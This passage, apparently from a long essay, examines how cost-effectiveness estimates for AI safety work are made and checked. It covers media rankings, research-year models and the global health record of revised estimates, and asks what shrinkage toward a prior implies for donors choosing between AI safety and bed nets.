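Two of the three corrections raise an estimate, and both came from the creator whose work was being estimated. Creators know their own figures and have a reason to speak up when a published score is too low. Trazzi also noticed the overcounted podcast, so competitors can catch estimates that are too high, but they seldom have the data.

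The ranking depends on the choice of measure as much as on the data. When Dickens recalculated it by views per dollar, without the quality judgements, Trazzi's TikTok channel came first. He and others thought a viewer's first minute was worth far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch replied that short clips rarely lead anyone to act, and preferred 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents.

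Some groups have measured whether media work changes people's minds or leads them to act. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these dangers, surveyed people who had seen its media work and found that an average of 22% had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. It estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people in total, but this relies on newspaper circulation figures that its founder thinks may be too high. Trazzi cited a video by the channel Siliconversations that got 80,000 views and led to 2,000 emails to politicians. An email is closer to a change in policy than a minute of viewing is, but the effect of these emails on policy is unknown.

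### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published models of programmes that train new researchers. It measured their output in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist who works on safety for 58 years, so the programme yields 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

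The models then adjust the results for real programmes in stages. These are the research years per million dollars after each one:

| Stage | Atlas Fellowship | Summer course | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research career | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and choice of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
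| Productivity, leaving the field, and delay | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last stage divides the results by 20 to 70, largely because the modellers valued research 20% less for each year it lies in the future. Someone who thinks the most useful research can't be done until AI is more advanced would reject that discount. But the four programmes rank in the same order in every row. Costs and participant numbers, which are relatively easy to check, are enough to produce that order, and the more speculative inputs changed only the gaps between the programmes.

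Those gaps could still be badly wrong. The modellers described most inputs as first guesses made after a moment's thought. The main organisers of the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students, were too busy to discuss its figures with them. The Center relied on its own opinion of how relevant each research topic is to safety, and the modellers acknowledged that switching between two plausible opinions could change the result by a factor of 1,000.

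Publishing the code allowed outsiders to look for mistakes. For comparison, the models also include hiring one scientist for a year at $500,000, which is estimated to yield 84 research years. When readers asked how, the modellers explained that they had imagined someone ten times as able as average who switches to a topic ten times as relevant as the reference one, with a small deduction for delay. A reader then searched the code for the tenfold ability factor and found that every ability setting was 1. The modellers must have applied the factor somewhere, because the published figure depends on it, but the reader could not find it in the full code. Without it, the scientist would produce about 17 research years per million dollars instead of 170, and the student group would go from slightly worse than hiring the scientist to eight times better.

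### Which parts anyone can check

| Part of an estimate | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Repeat the calculation |
| Sources | Ask whoever made the original estimate |
| Costs and audience | Accounts and viewing records |
| Opinions and actions | Surveys, or counts of emails and applications |
| Careers | Follow participants, ideally alongside similar people who were turned away |
| AI timelines | Wait for the forecast date |
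| Chance of catastrophe | Almost none |
| Risk that the work removed | None |

Forecasters can check predictions about AI's abilities within years and so build a track record. Predictions of catastrophe this century are harder to test, because even a century without one would barely help distinguish between very different estimates of the risk. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a risk of 0.75% and a risk of 25%, which differ by a factor of 33, and the century passes safely. That outcome had a 99.25% chance under the lower estimate and a 75% chance under the higher one, so they should end up 57% confident in the lower estimate.

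Even if we knew the outcome, we could not tell what the research contributed. GiveWell could compare Congolese children born before and after a net campaign because the provinces had their campaigns at different times. No such comparison is possible for AI safety research, because there is only one world and nobody will see how it would have fared with 1.7 fewer researcher-years.

Rough estimates can therefore differ enormously without either being shown to be wrong. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* took a couple of hours' work. On its low assumptions, a researcher saves about one life a year, slightly less than someone who donates £3,000. On its middle assumptions, a researcher does as much good as someone who donates £62.5 million a year, or 25,000 times as much as in the low case. The largest part of the gap comes from the assumed effect of the whole field,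 which is a 1% chance of a 1% cut in risk in the low case and a 50% chance of a 5% cut in the middle case. Neither case includes a separate probability of catastrophe, so the cuts must be in percentage points. A reader can work out the units from the arithmetic, but no data can show which case is closer to the truth.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025) whether anyone published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Dickens answered that nobody could do so with anything close to GiveWell's rigour, and that a rough estimate would need made-up inputs that readers would dispute and that would radically change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated. One of his own illustrates both points. He had recently modelled the value of a test for how AI models treat animals, and a contributor to the test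 replied that it had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what he had assumed, which by itself makes the test ten times as cost-effective.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date too quickly. Lines of research come and go within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. By contrast, one study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication. Zabel also thought that fewer small donors would act on the results, and that comparisons with health charities raise hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people count. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing estimates that each hold only under stated assumptions, so that donors could pick the assumptions closest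 to their own views.

Other obstacles are social. Austin, of the crowdfunding platform Manifund, said that people in a small field learn about one another by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, since they will have money to give whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. According to *GiveWell for AI safety* (May 2025), Open Philanthropy and the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy had published their criteria, while a few individual writers had reviewed organisations one by one.

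Longview advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. One of its grantmakers told Trazzi that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. Staff compare opportunities in technical research, training and policy in several parts of the world and look for those where an extra donation would do the most good. They also invite proposals on subjects they think others neglect, such as building safeguards into AI chips.

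At least one outside review has examined this process. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) assessed the fund for Giving What We Can, using public documents and some private ones, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Giving What We Can then recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Such a review can show whether grantmakers reason carefully, but that doesn't establish whether their grants made a catastrophe less likely.

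Austin had told Trazzi that Manifund would probably publish very rudimentary estimates soon, and the ranking of YouTube channels appeared five days later. When someone asked in April 2026 what else had come out, Austin replied that Manifund was not preparing any further analyses.

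## How far the global health record carries over to AI safety

Hardly anyone can check what AI safety work achieves, so people who doubt the estimates have turned to a field where checks were possible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Cost-effectiveness estimates in global health had good evidence behind them, and they fell sharply when someone examined them.
2. Estimates for AI safety work have weaker evidence behind them, and fewer people have examined them.
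3. Donors should therefore discount AI safety estimates at least as heavily.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since the most influential inputs to AI safety estimates are guesses about how much research reduces a risk that nobody has measured. The first is only partly true. DCP2 overstated the value of deworming by a factor of roughly 9 to 23, and GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with nets has more than tripled since early 2012. But of the nine GiveWell grants with both a forecast and a later estimate, as many did better than forecast as did worse. The conclusion also requires an estimate of how good AI safety projects usually are, which neither premise provides.

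### The case for a heavy discount

Jonah Sinick concluded from the rising estimates of the cost of saving a life that donors should look at an opportunity from several angles, give more weight to things they can judge fairly well, such as the quality of the people involved, and favour opportunities they know a lot about. He thought the revisions also counted in favour of cash transfers over bed nets, because less can go wrong when a charity hands out money.

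Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, applied the same history to AI in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (2013). He accepted that the far future matters most but doubted that anyone could influence it reliably. One of his examples was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group. He listed the early figures for VillageReach and deworming among the claims that had disappointed GiveWell, along with the claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50. He saw no reason to expect estimates to hold up better where the calculations were even looser.

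Wildeford attributed this to a lack of feedback. He cited the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when their subject stays the same and they learn how their judgements turned out, and badly when they predict behaviour without such feedback. People who forecast how a research paper will affect the far future don't get that feedback, so nothing corrects their optimism or their habit of overrating plans that need many steps to succeed. Wildeford acknowledged that other biases, such as dismissing whatever sounds absurd, work against speculative causes, but he expected the net effect to favour them.

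*Karthik Tadepalli's quick takes* points out another bias in comparisons with established charities. Estimates for projects that have not started are systematically too high compared with GiveWell's figures for programmes already running, because people who want to start a project are optimistic about the unknowns and some costs appear only once work begins. Hazem's comparison of a future research career with donations to GiveWell's charities has this bias.

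David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made related arguments more recently. He admires the global health work of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. But in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that the movement used to demand randomised trials or better data before giving money and had started to skip that step. A forum user, smountjoy, who had made this shift, attributed it to re-examining the arguments but agreed that it looked suspiciously like motivated reasoning. smountjoy also recalled Holden Karnofsky saying that he had started with a narrow focus only because it was practical. If so, Karnofsky didn't abandon a principle when he broadened his focus. But global health was practical partly because its estimates could be checked, and AI safety estimates have not become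 any easier to check.

### What shrinkage does to a very large estimate

An option that looks 1,000 times as good as a typical one is 3 above the mean on a log10 scale. Suppose the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5, so that the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 32. (GiveWell's range for nets in Uganda implies a standard deviation of about 0.43, or a factor of 2.7.) If the true values of such options have a standard deviation of 0.5, the shrinkage formula gives the estimate a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. A tenth of 3 is 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2, so the option is probably about twice as good as a typical one.

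| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Median best guess | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a factor of 3.2) | 0.10 | 2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1 (a factor of 10) | 0.31 | 8 times | 50 times |
| 1.5 (a factor of 32) | 0.50 | 32 times | 620 times |

If the error were as small as GiveWell's, the narrowest of these priors would give a median of 53 times instead of 2. The sceptics are therefore right that weaker evidence calls for a much larger discount, provided the prior is the same.

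The mean falls much less than the median because it depends heavily on small chances of enormous success. In the middle row, half of the mean comes from a 3% chance that the option is more than 330 times as good as a typical one. So someone can believe the project will probably achieve far less than its estimate and still find it worth funding.

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the prior. When the estimate has a weight of 0.1, a tenfold error in it changes the median by a factor of only 1.26 (10^0.1), while moving the centre of the prior tenfold changes the median by a factor of 7.9 (10^0.9). Replacing Hazem's 0.75% chance of catastrophe with Samotsvety's 25% raised the estimate for a research career 33-fold, but the shrunken median would rise only 1.4-fold with the narrowest prior and 2.9-fold with the middle one.

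The health record gives some idea of how large errors in estimates can be and how much health programmes differ in cost-effectiveness. It is little help in judging how much AI safety projects differ, or how a typical one compares with a bed net. One person who replied to Sinick in 2013 expected philanthropy to be less efficient where few other donors share the same goals, such as securing a good long-term future. That would leave more excellent opportunities unfunded and justify a wider prior. Thorstad argues for a low prior. He told Pierson and Gibert that species often last for millions of years, and that he knew of only one mammal that disease had wiped out, a rat confined to a single island. That is relevant to pandemics, but the history of extinctions is a weak guide to the risk from AI because no species has faced an AI more capable than itself.

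A log scale also cannot represent the harm that Michael Dickens fears, because it includes only positive values. Shrinking an estimate on a log scale therefore never takes it below zero, though a prior that included harmful projects could.

### Whether the estimate survives a cut

People who favour speculative causes often told Wildeford that their estimates would still look good if they were 1,000 times too high. Whether this holds for AI safety depends on the assumed risk and on which people are counted. For illustration, the table assumes that Hazem's researcher costs $200,000 a year to employ and takes Hazem's totals as published. It shows how many times more good that money does than the same amount given to GiveWell's top charities.

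| Risk of catastrophe and people counted | No cut | Cut by 10 | Cut by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75%, people now alive | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.75%, 90 billion people | 26 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 25%, people now alive | 75 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25%, 90 billion people | 850 | 85 | 8.5 |

A tenfold cut reverses the comparison in one row, and a hundredfold cut reverses it in three. Far larger estimates come from longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill treat bed nets as roughly the best near-term use of money, then argue that the best ways to help the far future do much more good. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that is an expected 80,000 lives saved at $12,500 each, over twice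 GiveWell's cost per life for nets. Their argument therefore depends on counting future people, and if there are trillions of them, a hundredfold cut will not put bed nets ahead.

Wildeford replied that a safety margin can be far too small for the errors it is meant to cover. He quoted Nate Silver on Moody's, a credit rating agency that once raised its estimated chance of default on top-rated securities by 50% as a precaution. Those securities defaulted about 200 times as often as the rating agencies had claimed. The estimated risk could change 160,000-fold depending on whether mortgage defaults were treated as independent or perfectly correlated.

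Shrinkage cuts noisier estimates more, rather than cutting every estimate by a fixed margin. At a weight of 0.1, a claim of 1,000 times shrinks to 2 times, a 500-fold cut, and a claim of a million times shrinks to 4 times, a 250,000-fold cut. These results depend on the normal prior, so the formula cannot settle a disagreement with someone who expects heavy tails.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues the opposite, that if a model implies extremely high stakes, even a 1% chance that it is right makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that the 1% needs evidence. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become very low. Longtermist estimates need something like it, because at a constant risk of 15%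 per century, humanity would last only about seven centuries on average, and preventing one catastrophe would save a fairly short future.

Thorstad says the hypothesis requires risk to be startlingly high today, to fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to give this combination a 1% chance, or even a 1 in 100,000 chance. He adds that anyone can invent futures in which the same action would do vast harm, so naming a possibility doesn't make it worth acting on.

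Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He was criticising an earlier paper in which, as he read it, Thorstad dismissed the time of perils hypothesis because the case for it was inconclusive. He also finds the invented bad futures much less credible than that hypothesis. Another commenter thought the real dispute was whether the hypothesis has a very low probability, say below 1 in 10,000. That seems right, and we cannot settle it by looking at past errors in health spreadsheets.

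The record is more useful for another of Thorstad's points, "shedding zeroes". Each doubtful assumption may remove only a couple of orders of magnitude, but several together can remove the whole advantage. Five independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, remove ten zeroes. A blogger he quotes arrives at 10^28 extra lives, which would still be enormous after losing ten zeroes, but Hazem's estimate would not be. Sinick described the same process on a smaller scale, listing minor problems that add up to a large loss for bed nets.

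### Upward revisions and the choice of causes

Some revisions were upward, such as those for cash transfers and New Incentives. The correction to Hazem's estimate was also upward, and larger than most of the cuts in global health. But even if errors are equally likely in both directions, the option with the highest estimate still needs a discount.

A defender of AI safety can answer that nobody picked it from the top of a ranked list. DCP2's deworming figure attracted donors because it was near the top of a table, whereas most people came to AI safety through arguments about what advanced AI might do. When Trazzi looked for public cost-effectiveness analyses in 2025, he knew of only one regular review, which had stopped in 2021 and contained no concrete measures of impact. An estimate that someone makes after choosing a cause cannot have influenced the choice, but it may still be too high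 because its author has a reason to hope for a large number.

Selection can also work on arguments. Thorstad describes what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People worried about extinction examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found each unlikely to kill everyone. They then turned to engineered pandemics and AI, where evidence is scarcest. Pierson and Gibert suggested that a sensible search would look like this, since any large risk that remains must be one nobody has been able to rule out. Thorstad agreed, but said that so many failed extinction scenarios should also lower one's confidence in the rest.

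How far they should lower it depends on why the earlier stories failed. If the people telling those stories tend to exaggerate danger, that counts against their claims about AI too. If the stories failed for reasons specific to asteroids or volcanoes, such as how rarely large ones strike or erupt, the failures are almost no evidence about AI.

The sceptics' evidence was also selected. Wildeford used a quiz by Benjamin Todd in which readers guess which of eight social programmes worked, and usually do badly. One programme that failed, the Even Start Family Literacy Program, had no effect on literacy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* asked whether Todd had sampled the programmes at random or chosen them for their surprising results. GiveWell investigated the deworming figure partly because it looked too good. Such examples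 show that intuition can fail badly, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

### Choosing among AI safety projects

The chance of catastrophe and the number of people at stake appear in every estimate of AI safety work, so cutting either one lowers all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves the projects' order unchanged. Donors who have already decided to fund AI safety might therefore think that the downward revisions don't concern them. A common discount matters when someone chooses between AI safety and bed nets, or decides how much to give to each.

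Other errors are specific to one project, and these can change the ranking. Suppose the cost-effectiveness of AI safety projects varies with a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 log scale. A theoretical research project is estimated to be 1,000 times as cost-effective as a typical project, with a standard error of 1.5 on that scale, and a training programme 100 times, with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinkage reduces the median estimate to 8 times for the research project and 40 times for the training programme. The training programme also has the higher mean, at 68 times against 52.

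The risk of doing harm can also change how AI safety projects rank, if some are more likely than others to speed up AI development. The global health record supports discounting projects more heavily when their estimates are rougher, even for a donor choosing only among AI safety projects.

### Bed nets, technical assistance and other comparisons

Bed nets are a poor model for AI safety work because they have been tested in trials and the people who receive them can be counted. GiveWell's grants for technical assistance are a closer match. In both cases, a small organisation tries to change what a much larger one does, and the larger one might have made the change anyway. According to GiveWell, trials are rarely feasible for technical assistance because suitable control groups are hard to find.

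The obstacles are also harder to identify. Families usually lack nets because nobody has paid for them, so a donor can be fairly sure money will help. A health programme may instead be failing because two ministries share responsibility for it and neither takes charge, as with deworming and iron tablets in Indian schools. GiveWell found such problems difficult to assess from a distance. Funders of AI policy work face a similar difficulty when they have to judge whether a government lacks expertise, staff or the will to act.

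Outside events often disrupted the plans. The World Food Programme took over Liberia's national medical stores. In Malawi, a cyclone and then a cholera outbreak delayed the training of health workers for the malaria vaccine, and a presidential election delayed the vaccine in Kenya. Two of the five programmes needed unplanned grants of $1 million or more. A detailed model made in advance would have left out most of these problems.

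If technical assistance is the right comparison, GiveWell's experience supports wide ranges for AI safety estimates better than it supports a large downward correction. The later estimates for the four programmes with forecasts were between 0.7 and 1.8 times what GiveWell had expected, with no general fall. But apart from the one for the malaria vaccine, the ranges around the later estimates imply errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 on the log scale. That is more uncertainty after the work than GiveWell had about nets before a campaign.

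The comparison fails at the last step, from a programme's immediate results to its final benefit. Once GiveWell knows how many more children took iron tablets, it can use trials to estimate the benefit. India also planned a survey of diet and health for 2026, and GiveWell said that if childhood anaemia had not clearly fallen in the states it had supported, that would be evidence against a large rise in coverage. AI safety has no such evidence linking its immediate results to lower risk. Safety research may also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, whereas a health ministry that wastes its advisers' help rarely makes the disease worse.

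Comparing AI safety work to things other than global health gives different priors. A commenter on Wildeford's essay likened speculative causes to technology start-ups, where investors accept a higher risk of losing everything for a much larger possible gain, which suggests a heavy-tailed prior. The failed social programmes Wildeford cites suggest a prior centred near zero. Thorstad looks at the AI safety community's past predictions. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanobots would destroy humanity. He founded MIRI, under another name, to build a superhuman AI that could prevent this, but later decided that such an AI was the greater danger. None of these comparisons is clearly wrong, and a training fellowship, a policy group and a mathematics project may each fit a different one.

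### Estimates that nobody has revised

Few AI safety estimates have a history of downward revisions, but that is weak evidence of their accuracy, because errors can go unnoticed for years. DCP2's deworming figure went uncorrected for five years, and Evidence Action's data on chlorine use looked excellent until someone checked them independently.

An unrevised figure is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed a mistake. Suppose half of all published estimates are badly wrong. If active critics give each wrong estimate a 50% chance of being corrected every year, an estimate that goes unrevised for five years has only a 3% chance of being badly wrong. If the yearly chance of correction is 5%, that figure is 44%, down only slightly from 50%. AI safety estimates are probably closer to the second case. Hazem's wrong figure for the risk of catastrophe came to light because a member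 of the forecasting group it cited happened to read the article.

Commenters on *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* discussed how to tell whether MIRI was as useless as the failed social programmes. One suggested watching for diminishing returns from its research, outsiders making faster progress on the same problems, or independent reviewers consistently rejecting its assumptions. These signs could expose poor research, but even good research might not make a catastrophe less likely. Another suggestion was to give MIRI $150 million for research that should produce clear results within a decade, then wait 15 to 20 years. That test would be too slow if the decisive period comes within a few years, as the field's forecasters now expect.

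More elaborate models also rest on untested assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. It also tries other values, including a starting probability of 25%. Across its variations, doing more early on of the safety work that customers pay for lowers the probability by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points. These variations show how much the answer depends on the assumptions, but nobody has observed what a pause would do.

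### What donors would do differently

In 2013, Wildeford went back to donating to GiveWell's top charities, except when a donation could teach him something. A donor who shares his doubts but wants to fund AI safety could follow Sinick and rely more on track record and judgements about people. GiveWell is taking a similar approach to technical assistance, with plans to visit more programmes and find people who know the work well but have no stake in its success.

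In AI safety, a track record consists mostly of finished papers, trained researchers and predictions. Pierson and Gibert pointed out that effective altruists had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI long before most people did. Thorstad replied that effective altruists had predicted extinction-level catastrophes, which have not happened. Both points are fair. Early warnings about AI's importance are a reason to trust the same people's views on how fast it will advance. They are weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, and almost no evidence about how much a given project lowers that chance.

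People who favour acting on the best guess don't see uncertainty as a reason to hold back. Wildeford compared speculative causes to a $2 lottery ticket with a $100 prize and unknown odds, somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found the bet uninviting, but the ticket is worth about $5.30 to someone who considers every probability in that range equally likely. Even at odds of 1 in 39, the middle of the range on a log scale, it is worth $2.60. A commenter suggested that people are right to avoid such bets because whoever sells the tickets sets the rules to their own advantage. Nobody rigs the odds in nature, but organisations seeking donations have a motive like the ticket seller's, so some suspicion is reasonable. Wildeford later went on to run IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy.

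Donors often compromise by spreading money across several causes, but this doesn't by itself raise the expected good. If one project is expected to do 10 units of good per dollar and another 8, moving money to the second lowers the expected total, however uncertain both figures are. Spreading does help when the best project does less good with each extra dollar, as it will for a large funder, or when donors learn something from a small grant that improves later ones. Donors whose goal is to avoid achieving nothing gain less from funding ten AI safety projects than they might expect, because all ten depend on the same assumptions about AI.

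Paying for checks has the widest appeal because both sides would learn from them. Wildeford thought good opportunities were rare because many promising organisations did not measure their impact well enough for donors to learn anything. GiveWell's lessons from technical assistance suggest creating more of them by recording the starting point, writing down what should happen and by when, using measures that appear in the cost-effectiveness model, and having someone other than the grantee collect the data. A funder of AI safety fellowships could do all of this by tracking the careers of accepted and rejected applicants.

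Such checks would do little to settle whether AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets. In the example of an option that looks 1,000 times as good as usual, the error had a variance of 2.25 (1.5²). If 2 of that comes from the chance of catastrophe and the effect of research on it, and 0.25 from measurable things such as costs and careers, then measuring those things perfectly raises the weight on the estimate from 0.31 to 0.33. If the estimate itself stays the same, the median rises from 8 to 10 times as good as usual. Checks are more useful to a donor choosing between two AI safety projects, because much of the unmeasurable error is common to both and cancels out of the comparison.
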